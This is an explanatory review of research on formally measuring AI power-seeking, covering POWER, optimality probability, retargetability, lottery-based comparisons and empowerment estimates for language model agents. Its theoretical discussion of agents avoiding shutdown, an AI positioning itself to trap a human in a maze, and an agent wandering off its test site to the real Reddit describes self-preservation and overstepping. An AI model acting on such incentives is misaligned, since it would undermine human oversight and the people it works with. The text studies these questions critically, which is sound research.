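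Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, extended POWER to two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They assumed that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human's policy can be treated as fixed while the AI learns. For each reward function, the human agent first learned its best policy while the AI moved at random. The researchers then froze that policy and let the AI learn the best response for its own reward function. An agent's POWER at a pair of positions is its expected future reward from there, averaged over many pairs of reward functions and scaled as before. The human's score is a kind of suboptimal POWER, because its policy is no longer optimal once the AI stops moving at random.

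When the two agents always shared a reward function, they had the same POWER at every pair of positions. Harris and simonsdsuo also gave the agents unrelated reward functions in the 31-cell maze and calculated the correlation between their POWER across all pairs of positions. A negative correlation means that positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

| Agents | May share a cell | May not share a cell |
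|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Farsighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even though the two agents' goals were unrelated. In one comparison between short-sighted agents, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood next to the human in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where the AI had more options.

Forbidding the agents to share a cell reversed that comparison, to 0.640 and 0.651, because an AI in the next cell now blocked the human's way. Both agents had less POWER when they were side by side, and this shared interest in staying apart made the correlation less negative, but for farsighted agents the same rule made the correlation more negative. The AI had its highest POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to block the exit. Signs of this trap appeared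 rather suddenly above γ = 0.9. Harris notes that the AI must give up options to stand in the exit, and that it valued being able to block the human more than actually doing so.

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers drew the rewards. Each agent received an independent random reward for every combination of the two positions, so whenever the AI moved, the human faced a different set of rewards. Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledge this indirect interaction in a footnote. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other, the AI's position would not affect the human and the correlation would be exactly zero. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 are therefore weak evidence that agents with unrelated goals conflict in general. The corridor trap is better evidence, because there the AI physically restricts where the human can go. Harris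 and simonsdsuo describe their conclusions as based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

The amount of computation also grows quickly as agents are added. Two agents in this maze have 961 possible pairs of positions, and a third agent would raise the number of combinations to 29,791.

### Power over a teammate

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure a teammate's power over an agent as how much the teammate could reduce the agent's expected return by choosing the most harmful action for a single step, with everyone otherwise following their usual policies. If all of the teammate's actions give the agent the same expected return, the teammate has no power over it.

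For example, in a small two-player game, each player gets 3 if both play X. If one plays X and the other switches to Z, the one who played X gets nothing. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the other does. Playing X therefore gives the other player a power of 3, and playing Y gives them none. Li and Dennis subtract λ times this power from the reward, where λ sets how much the player minds being dependent. X is then worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the player should prefer Y once λ exceeds 1/3.

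They also trained agents in a simulated kitchen, where one agent could get only onions and the other only tomatoes. The agents could share a nearby pot or use private pots further away. Soups had to be all onion or all tomato, and neither agent could take an ingredient back out. The agents could make the most soups, 9 in total, if one of them used the shared pot, but the other could then ruin that agent's soup with one wrong ingredient. If both used their private pots, they made 8. Agents trained only on the task earned an average return of 104.9, and the power over them, summed over an episode, averaged 217 for one and 204 for the other. With a power penalty of λ = 0.25, the return fell by a tenth to 94.4, but the power fell by about 60%, to 86 and 77.

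In a more dangerous version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. When the agents were trained only on the task, the power over them averaged about 140,000 and 242,000. Adding a penalty with λ = 0.0001 lowered this to less than 140 for each and again reduced the return by about a tenth.

This measure uses the task's own reward and the policies the agents actually follow, so nobody has to choose a distribution of goals or solve for optimal play, but it requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and try a different action. It also misses harm that takes more than one step. In the maze, the AI needed several moves to trap the human, and one hostile move followed by normal behaviour would probably have done the human little harm. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

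### Which goals go into the average?

The distribution of reward functions can change the result completely. Turner and colleagues note that if the distribution contains only one reward function, and it rewards being in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER of any state. With a single reward function, POWER measures only how good a state is for one task. If the office robot's only task were to deliver a parcel to room A, it would have no more POWER with the key than without it.

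The choice of reward distribution can change how much more power one position gives than another, even when their order stays the same. Suppose an environment has 1,000 places, and a farsighted agent could reach and stay in 100 of them from one position and 200 from another. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is 0.990 in the first position and 0.995 in the second, an increase of half a percent, because the best of 100 random rewards is already close to the maximum. If each goal instead gives a reward of 1 in a single randomly chosen place and 0 everywhere else, POWER doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

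All the Gladstone AI experiments described here drew each reward independently from a uniform distribution. Harris and simonsdsuo write that real rewards are sparser and often follow power laws, in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, and they suggest testing such distributions. POWER requires bounded rewards, so a researcher would have to cut the power law off, and where they cut it could also affect the result.

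POWER also depends on how finely the model divides the world, because each state gets its own random reward. When room A is a single state, the robot has a POWER of 0.5 inside it and 0.75 in the corridor with the master key. If the modeller instead divides A into ten squares that the robot can walk between, and leaves B and C whole, the figures for a farsighted robot become 10/11 and 12/13, or about 0.91 and 0.92. The key still opens the same doors, but the difference in POWER has shrunk from 0.25 to about 0.01.

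A reader of Harris's post questioned the averaging, arguing that a machine built to make paperclips might be useless for any other purpose, yet we would call it powerful if it were extremely good at making them. One answer is that POWER describes positions, and an agent with a single known goal needs a different calculation, such as the gain from power on that goal. Tarsney showed that some comparisons of power can't be settled without information about the agent's goals, and choosing a distribution of reward functions settles those too. A developer who knows roughly what jobs an agent will get could draw the reward functions from those jobs, and the result would probably mean more than an average over randomly generated rewards.

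Often nobody has that knowledge, especially about future systems. Turner and colleagues therefore also compare positions without choosing a single distribution. They consider the different ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, and ask which position has more POWER in most of those cases.

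## Do most goals favour the more powerful position?

A position's POWER is an average over goals, so it doesn't show how many of those goals would lead an agent to choose that position. Turner and colleagues measure this with optimality probability, which is the share of reward functions, under a stated distribution, for which an action is optimal.

In the office robot example, let every state have an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The robot can enter room A at once, or pick up the master key and then enter any of the three rooms. If it cares only about the next step, it compares the reward in room A with the reward in the corridor with the key, so picking up the key is optimal for half of all reward functions. That share rises to 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1. The 75% is the sum of two cases. In two-thirds of reward functions, B or C has a higher reward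 than A. In another twelfth, A is the best room but the corridor has an even higher reward, so the robot picks up the key to spend a step there before entering A.

These percentages apply to one way of drawing the rewards. To get a result for every distribution, Turner and colleagues group each reward function with all the others that use the same numbers in a different order.

### Swapping the rewards

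*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with a simplified version of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish the game at a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders.

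| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man should stay alive in four of the six cases. The same is true for any three different numbers, because each outcome gets the highest number in two of the six arrangements. A set of reward functions like this one, with every arrangement of the same numbers, is called an orbit.

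The argument also works when the agent keeps moving and collecting rewards. In the main example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go left or right, and each side has two inner rooms. On the left, it can stay in the first room or alternate between the two. On the right, it can do the same or stay in the second room.

If a reward function makes going left strictly better, then swapping the reward of each room on the left with that of the matching room on the right makes going right strictly better. After the swap, the best plan on the left has a counterpart on the right that earns what the left plan used to earn. Every plan on the left now earns what its counterpart on the right used to earn, which was less than the best left plan earned. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions that favour left can't turn into the same one that favours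 right. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour right as favour left.

The extra option on the right can break this tie in favour of the right. If the second room on each side pays 1 and everything else pays 0, an agent can collect 1 at every step on the right but only every other step on the left. Swapping the two sides leaves this reward function unchanged, so it adds to the number favouring the right without producing a counterpart that favours the left.

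Turner and colleagues prove the same thing about POWER by rearranging whole distributions of reward functions instead of single ones. For any bounded distribution, at least as many rearrangements give more POWER to the position with more options as give more to the position with fewer. "Most" in these theorems therefore means only at least half of the reward functions that favour one position over the other. A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere favours neither.

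### When the argument applies

The theorem behind this example, Proposition 6.9, compares two actions available in the same state. Its main condition is that, after some pairs of states are swapped, everything the agent could do after the second action matches, step by step, something it could do after the first. If this holds, and no third action also leads to the states reachable through these two, the first action is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. The corresponding conclusion about POWER instead requires that the agent cannot return to its starting state after the second action. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it only removes options.

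The step-by-step match is hard to achieve, and the office robot example lacks it. If the robot enters room A, it collects that room's reward from the next step onwards. If it picks up the key instead, it can't be in any room until one step later, so no plan with the key exactly matches entering A at once.

Theorem 6.13 avoids this difficulty by covering only agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the long-run share of time spent in each state matters, not what happens on the way. The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If the larger set contains a counterpart of everything in the smaller one, and no other pattern worth choosing passes through the same states, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. The office robot's three long-run patterns are staying in A, staying in B and staying in C. The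 set containing B and C includes a counterpart of A, so under most reward functions a patient robot ends up in B or C, both of which require the key.

A corollary covers shutdown. Suppose an agent has more than one state in which it could stay forever. For any one of them, most reward functions make ending up there no better than ending up somewhere else. A robot therefore tends not to stay permanently in the centre of a room, though it may still pass through. But models usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so the agent can end up elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown altogether.

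The full game of Pac-Man works the same way. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a final state that never changes. Only a player who stays alive can reach the thousands of other long-run patterns, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids immediate death. These reward functions are defined over all the game's states, and most look nothing like the usual score.

These theorems apply only when parts of an environment closely resemble each other. Turner and colleagues expect such resemblances in the simulated worlds researchers commonly use, like one where a robot moves among three similar rooms. They acknowledge that irregular chance events can break the resemblance. If only room B's lock sometimes jams, going to B is no longer a relabelled version of going to C.

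### A powerful position can be a detour

Optimal agents don't always head for positions with more POWER, even though POWER measures how well an optimal agent can do. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment and a very farsighted agent. Going north leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

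An office building with a storeroom and a landing gives the same numbers. A robot in the storeroom can stay there for good or walk on to the landing, which leads to two offices where it can also stay for good. From the storeroom, the robot can therefore choose the best of three final places, for an average reward of 3/4. From the landing, it can choose only the better of the two offices, for an average of 2/3.

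The three places are equally likely to have the highest reward. The robot should go north if the storeroom has it, and straight to the landing if one of the two offices does, because going to the storeroom first would delay it by a step.

| First move | POWER of the next position | Share of reward functions for which the move is optimal | Average loss per step if the move is barred |
|---|---|---|---|
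| North, to the storeroom | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| North-east, to the landing | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The last column explains the difference. If the storeroom is the best place and the robot may not go north, it gets the second best of three random rewards, which averages 1/2 instead of 3/4, so it loses an average of 1/4 per step. The storeroom is best for a third of reward functions, so the average loss over all of them is 1/12, exactly the difference in POWER. A robot that may not go north-east can still reach every final place through the storeroom. It loses at most one step's reward, which is negligible over an unlimited future.

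The gain from going north is therefore large for a minority of goals and zero for the rest. POWER depends on the size of these gains, while optimality probability depends only on how many goals favour each move. A robot that had to move before learning its goal should go north, but one that already knows its goal will go north-east two times out of three. A researcher therefore can't infer from a position's high POWER score how many goals give an agent a reason to go there.

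The two numbers do agree at a certain kind of fork, where two actions lead to entirely separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a counterpart of the other. For a farsighted agent, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to give more POWER. The storeroom is not on such a fork, because both routes lead to the two offices. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

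### Agents that are not optimal

All these theorems assume that the agent finds the best policy and can observe the full state of its environment. Turner and colleagues cautioned that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state, and that even policies that outperform humans are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expected their main conclusions to carry over to these cases but had not proved it.

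Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. They treat a decision-maker as a procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces each outcome with a certain probability. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if one way of rearranging the setting always reverses a preference for the first set. In the Pac-Man example, whenever a setting makes death more likely than survival, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes survival more likely than death.

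Retargetability also gives a stronger result than "at least half". If n rearrangements each reverse the preference, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour the second set as favour the first. The proof is again by counting, since each setting that favours the first set comes with n settings of its own that favour the second. For an optimal Pac-Man, death can be swapped with either fruit, so the ratio is at least two to one, and with a thousand outcomes besides death it would be at least a thousand to one.

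Many kinds of procedure meet the condition. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and sends Pac-Man to his death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 for any of the other five numbers saves him. Another picks one of the three outcomes at random, whatever the setting, so Pac-Man survives two times in three. A "stubborn" procedure that always picks death is not retargetable, because changing the setting makes no difference.

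The theorem implies little about motives. The random procedure has no goal, and it usually survives only because there are more ways to survive than to die. A larger set of outcomes also doesn't always involve more power. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. If the player picks whichever of five actions has the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead to another action as lead to "down". This is only because there are four other actions, and it would still be true if "down" led to the most powerful position in the game. The theorem concerns power only when the agent needs a powerful position to reach the larger set of outcomes.

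For trained agents, the setting is what the developers choose before training, including the reward function, and the procedure is the whole training process. A trained agent need not have the reward as its goal. As Turner and Tadepalli note, rewards change the agent's network during training but don't guarantee that the agent will pursue reward in new situations. The theorem can still apply, because it requires only that different rewards in training produce suitably different behaviour afterwards.

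Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because people want agents they can direct to many tasks. This is plausible, but an agent can be useful for many tasks without being retargetable to every outcome. If a firm trained its office robots never to touch keys, it could still direct them to any unlocked room, but no delivery address would make them unlock room B. Whether the theorem applies to these robots depends on whether they still avoid touching keys when the firm changes the rewards, which the firm would have to test.

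### Four ways to compare power

Tarsney objects that these theorems rely on a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of rewards collected along the way, and on particular kinds of environment. He instead considers any finite series of choices and chance events that ends in a final outcome. At each point, each strategy available to the agent gives a lottery, meaning a probability for each possible outcome. The more powerful position has the wider range of lotteries.

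Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways. For each, he asks how an agent with randomly generated goals would choose between a stronger and a weaker position. His agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He assumes that any rearrangement of its utilities is as likely as any other, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally.

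| What makes a position stronger | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other position offers, and more | More often than the other |
| It extends the other position's lotteries in every direction | Almost always |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and more | At least as often as the other |
| It extends a relabelled copy in every direction | More often than the other |

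In the first case, the extra lotteries never make the agent worse off, and they make it better off for some goals. In the second case, the agent can take the best lottery from the weaker position and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This makes the agent better off whatever its goals are, so it will accept a small enough risk of disaster to reach the stronger position.

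The third comparison is closest to the one Turner and colleagues use, and it gives the weakest result. Suppose one position offers a single lottery, with a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. The other position offers two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the second position is stronger. Yet agents will choose the second position only if they prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, as half of all agents do. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have chosen the second position anyway.

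The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, warns that it is easy to define power so that its usefulness is true by definition but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still show when an agent would take a risk for power. He concedes that real choices will rarely, if ever, meet his first two definitions, because almost every action closes off some possibility.

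He also proves that no ranking of all positions could predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It prefers the first position, where it can be certain of a good outcome, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0. It prefers the second position, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

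Rearranging the utilities doesn't change either agent's choice. All ten versions of the agent that is easy to please choose the first position, and all ten versions of the other agent choose the second. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing which kind of goal is more common.

This uncertainty matters less as the available power approaches the maximum. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could serve its goals better. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects his results to be more informative about an AI system with a good chance of gaining such power than about one in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and pursuing power is risky and requires sacrifices.

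### The goals that people actually assign

Counting rearrangements gives every order of the same rewards equal weight. In the office, two of the three possible addresses for a parcel require the key, but if 95 of every 100 parcels go to room A, only 5% of deliveries reward picking up the key. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are much more likely than others, because people usually try to choose a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

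Like POWER, the count depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this conclusion, developers could prevent agents from resisting shutdown by offering them Dreamland instead. One could object that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. Thorstad sympathises with this objection, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

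Thorstad's main objection is that we can learn little about any actual agent from rearrangements. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. A crime comes out best in 18 of the 24 rearrangements of these numbers, but it does not follow that he could easily have become a criminal. His upbringing and capacity for moral learning made some values much more likely than others, and listing more crimes would not change that. He argues that the same may be true of a capable AI system with reasonably good training. He distinguishes what would help with a goal from what an agent will pursue, and the theorems concern only what would help.

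The answer therefore depends mainly on the training process. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that a trained agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training rewards don't determine the value of states that never came up in training, so those values can be rearranged without contradicting the rewards. Thorstad's objection applies to the goals that remain consistent with training, because a system that has learned a good deal about human values may be far more likely to extend them sensibly than at random.

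An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems don't prove this. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. But when people want different toppings and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting a favourite only if the others can't prevent it.

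## Can power be measured as influence over future states?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Like POWER, it describes a position without reference to any one task, but calculating it doesn't require choosing a distribution of goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in two papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a single quantity underlying several things that living creatures strive for, such as sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, each of which brings more options. The board game Othello offered a precedent, since players do better on average if they keep more moves available. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), the same researchers suggested that empowerment could indicate the direction in which organisms evolve.

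### Counting the futures an agent can choose

The definition comes from the theory of communication, with the agent's actions as the message and its own later observation as the signal received. The mutual information between the two is the average number of bits that the observation reveals about the actions. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, so Klyubin and colleagues use the highest value that any set of frequencies gives, which engineers call the channel capacity. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

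Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the observation after the last of them, I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do. An agent that sits still all day has as much of it as one that makes full use of its options.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, show that the formula becomes very simple in a deterministic environment. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. When the environment is deterministic, no uncertainty remains, so mutual information equals the first term, which is greatest when all reachable observations are equally likely. If there are k of them, the empowerment is log₂ k.

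When the office robot has the master key, it can be in any of three rooms after one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When it is in a room it can't leave, it can only be in that room after one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Klyubin and colleagues use an open grid where an agent can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, so after n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

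| Steps | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |

Most of the sequences add nothing to empowerment, because going left and then up leads to the same cell as going up and then left. Actions also add less when they are unreliable. A robot that can choose between two rooms has 1 bit of empowerment, but if it ends up in the wrong room one time in ten, it has only 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, it has none.

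Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the grid that the agent could push and see, five-step empowerment near the box rose to up to 7.79 bits, because the agent could bring about some 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. An agent that could push the box but not see it had 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. By the same logic, a program that could delete files on a server, but never observe any effect of doing so, would gain no empowerment from that ability. This is a serious gap in a measure of an agent's power over other people's property.

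Doubling the number of reachable observations always adds exactly one bit to empowerment. When the farsighted agent's choice of places grows from 100 to 200, its empowerment over a long enough horizon rises from 6.64 to 7.64 bits, while its POWER with uniform random rewards rises by half a percent.

### The choice of horizon

Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps n is arbitrary and unrelated to the agent's discount rate. The choice of n can determine the result. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or between 11 and 46 reachable cells. When n is 1, only the adjacent walls matter, so Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a room with walls just one step away can score the same as an agent in an open field. When n is large enough for the agent to cross the maze, every cell scores log₂ 100,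 or 6.64 bits, and the measure no longer distinguishes between positions.

Letting the horizon grow without limit doesn't remove the need to choose one, because Turner and colleagues show that empowerment may not converge. Suppose an agent starts in a hall and must enter one of two side rooms on its first step, return on its second, and so on. Its empowerment is 1 bit over an odd number of steps, when it can end in either room, and 0 over an even number, when it always ends in the hall. POWER avoids this problem because it averages over the steps. In this example, with uniform random rewards, it approaches 7/12 as the discount rate approaches 1.

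Their third objection is that two environments can have the same empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control. For example, suppose a robot in each of two small buildings enters one of two corridors on its first step and one of two rooms on its second, and then stays there. In the first building, each corridor leads only to the room on its own side, while in the second, each corridor leads to both rooms. The robot can be in two places after any number of steps in either building, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But if the left corridor and the right room both contain a reward, only the robot in the second building can collect both. At a discount rate of 0.5, POWER is higher in the second building, at about 0.67 compared with 0.62 in the first.

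To fix this, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the agent's influence over its whole path, not just where it ends up. Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for using a sequence of observations instead of only the last one, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) mentions the same generalisation. The first building has two possible paths and the second has four, so the scores become 1 bit and 2 bits. However, an agent confined to two squares can stay or switch at each step, so it has 2ⁿ paths over n steps and scores n bits. Salge and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an agent can sense every action it has taken. Every sequence of actions then produces a different observation, so all positions score the same again.

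### Influence that serves no goal

Even with a suitable horizon, a position can score highly for influence nobody would want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways for a robot to assist a human who has three steps and one of four possible goals. In the first, the robot blocks the way to all four goals but lets the human play with a board of seven switches. The human can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. In the second, the switches are frozen but the human can go to any goal. The human can reach one of the four goals on one of the three steps or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories and an empowerment of 3.70 bits.

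An assistant that maximised the human's empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave the human unable to achieve anything. Adding more switches or more steps widens the gap without limit. A researcher using POWER could avoid this by drawing reward functions only from the four goals. The nearest equivalent with empowerment is to leave the switches out of the observation. But deciding what to leave out requires some judgement about which goals matter, and empowerment was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

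Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how closely the two ideas of power agree in environments that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five possible outcomes, and treated every outcome as a goal. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a score that rises with the human's chances of attaining each goal. The average correlation between the rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, so the two rankings put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Agreement is probably lower in real environments, where some outcomes are useless.

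Empowerment is thus meant to measure the power a position gives. It can't measure how much power helps on a particular task, because its formula doesn't include a task.

### Estimating influence from text

An exact calculation is impractical for a language model browsing the web. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate how much influence an agent exerts in records of its behaviour. They call this quantity effective empowerment, and their method of estimating it EELMA. The formula is

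E(π) = average of log₂ [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)],

where π is the agent's policy, s is a state it visits, a is the action it takes there, and s* is a state that follows. The number of steps between s and s* is random, and each further step is less likely than the one before by a factor of γ. The fraction compares how likely the future state was given the agent's action with how likely it was before anyone knew the action. If the action makes no difference to the future, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

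Effective empowerment uses the agent's actual action frequencies instead of maximizing over them. A robot in the corridor with the master key has an effective empowerment of 1.58 bits if it enters each of the three rooms equally often. If it enters room A 95% of the time and divides the rest equally between B and C, it has 0.34 bits. If it always enters room B, it has zero bits, because its action is completely predictable. The key and the doors are the same in each case, and all three robots may be delivering every parcel correctly. Effective empowerment therefore depends on the agent and its mix of jobs as well as on the environment.

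In a small game, one can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each state follows each action. Counting fails with ordinary text because the same state can be worded in many ways, and each wording would be counted as a new state. EELMA handles this in four steps.

1. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
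2. A neural network receives the present observation and a batch of candidate future observations, only one of which really followed. It learns to give the real one the highest score. Researchers call this contrastive learning.
3. The network learns the same exercise with the agent's action as an additional clue.
4. For each real future observation, the program subtracts the score without the action from the score with it, then averages the differences.

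If knowing the action makes the real future easier to pick out, the difference between the two scores is positive. This difference only approximates mutual information, because errors in the two scores may not cancel. Some estimates are negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

Song and colleagues checked the method in text versions of two games where counting also works. In one, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks between three rods and could not place a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the estimates from counting. The estimates also followed an intuitive order, with an agent shut in by fixed boxes scoring lowest, one with an open route higher, and one that could push the boxes away highest.

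The results were less consistent when the researchers had a language model rephrase the observations. In the main comparison, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for counting. But an appendix gives an average EELMA estimate of 0.025 bits for the rephrased Tower of Hanoi, when the correct figure was about 0.295. The grid estimate was closer, at 0.155 bits when the correct figure was 0.134. So the evidence that EELMA copes with varied wording is good for the grid but doubtful for the harder Tower of Hanoi.

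Other tests in the same games confirm how much the score depends on the agent. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The power available to the agent stayed the same, because the rules of the games had not changed.

### Websites and customer service

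Song and colleagues then applied EELMA to WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out realistic tasks on copies of websites. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on a code-hosting site, Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. They compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success that takes more steps. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites, though with only four models on each. The online shop showed no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning about prices, and that the agents already had all the influence they needed.

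Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were, did no better than 0.16. But much of the relationship seems to come from speed. Song and colleagues list full results for the 12 combinations that use the three OpenAI models. For these, the rank correlation with effective empowerment works out at 0.43 for discounted reward and 0.10 for success rate. On the Reddit copy, o3 had the highest success rate of the three, 17%, and the lowest effective empowerment, 0.39 bits. GPT-4o succeeded less often, 14% of the time, but it took about 14 steps per success compared with about 20 for o3, and its effective empowerment was 0.71 bits.

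Some high scores came from agents that were lost. In 43 of 106 attempts at the Reddit tasks, Qwen left the test site, often for the real Reddit, where it could not complete its task. As a result, it visited a wide variety of pages, which inflated its score.

The second benchmark, τ-bench, consists of customer-service jobs that an agent does by calling software tools. On airline jobs, three Qwen models of increasing size scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their discounted reward. On retail jobs the order reversed. All three models failed at least 93% of the time, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. These commands measurably influenced what the models saw next but didn't help them do the job.

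### Why the correlation is weak evidence about tasks

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a measure of an agent's general capability, and its correlation with reward supports that use. But a more capable agent may score higher on both measures, so the correlation should not be taken as evidence that the tasks reward power.

An office without keys illustrates the problem. All three rooms are open, and each receives a third of the parcels. A robot has nothing to acquire, so the gain from power is zero. One robot ignores the address and always goes to room A. A second recognises parcels for A but takes all the others to B. A third reads every address correctly.

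| Robot | Parcels delivered correctly | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the address | 1/3 | 0 |
| Recognises only A | 2/3 | 0.92 |
| Reads every address | 1 | 1.58 |

The two columns agree perfectly because reading addresses makes the robots' actions more varied and their deliveries more accurate. Power does not cause the agreement. Similarly, GPT-4o may do well on both measures because it gets stuck less often.

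The theoretical argument for a correlation doesn't close this gap. Song and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem, which states that the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the agent's average return. Here β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions, e is about 2.718, and the return includes a bonus for varied behaviour. The theorem applies to a very farsighted agent and averages over random goals spread evenly across all states. An agent with high effective empowerment must therefore do fairly well on average, but the theorem implies nothing about any one task, and an agent with low effective empowerment might do just as well.

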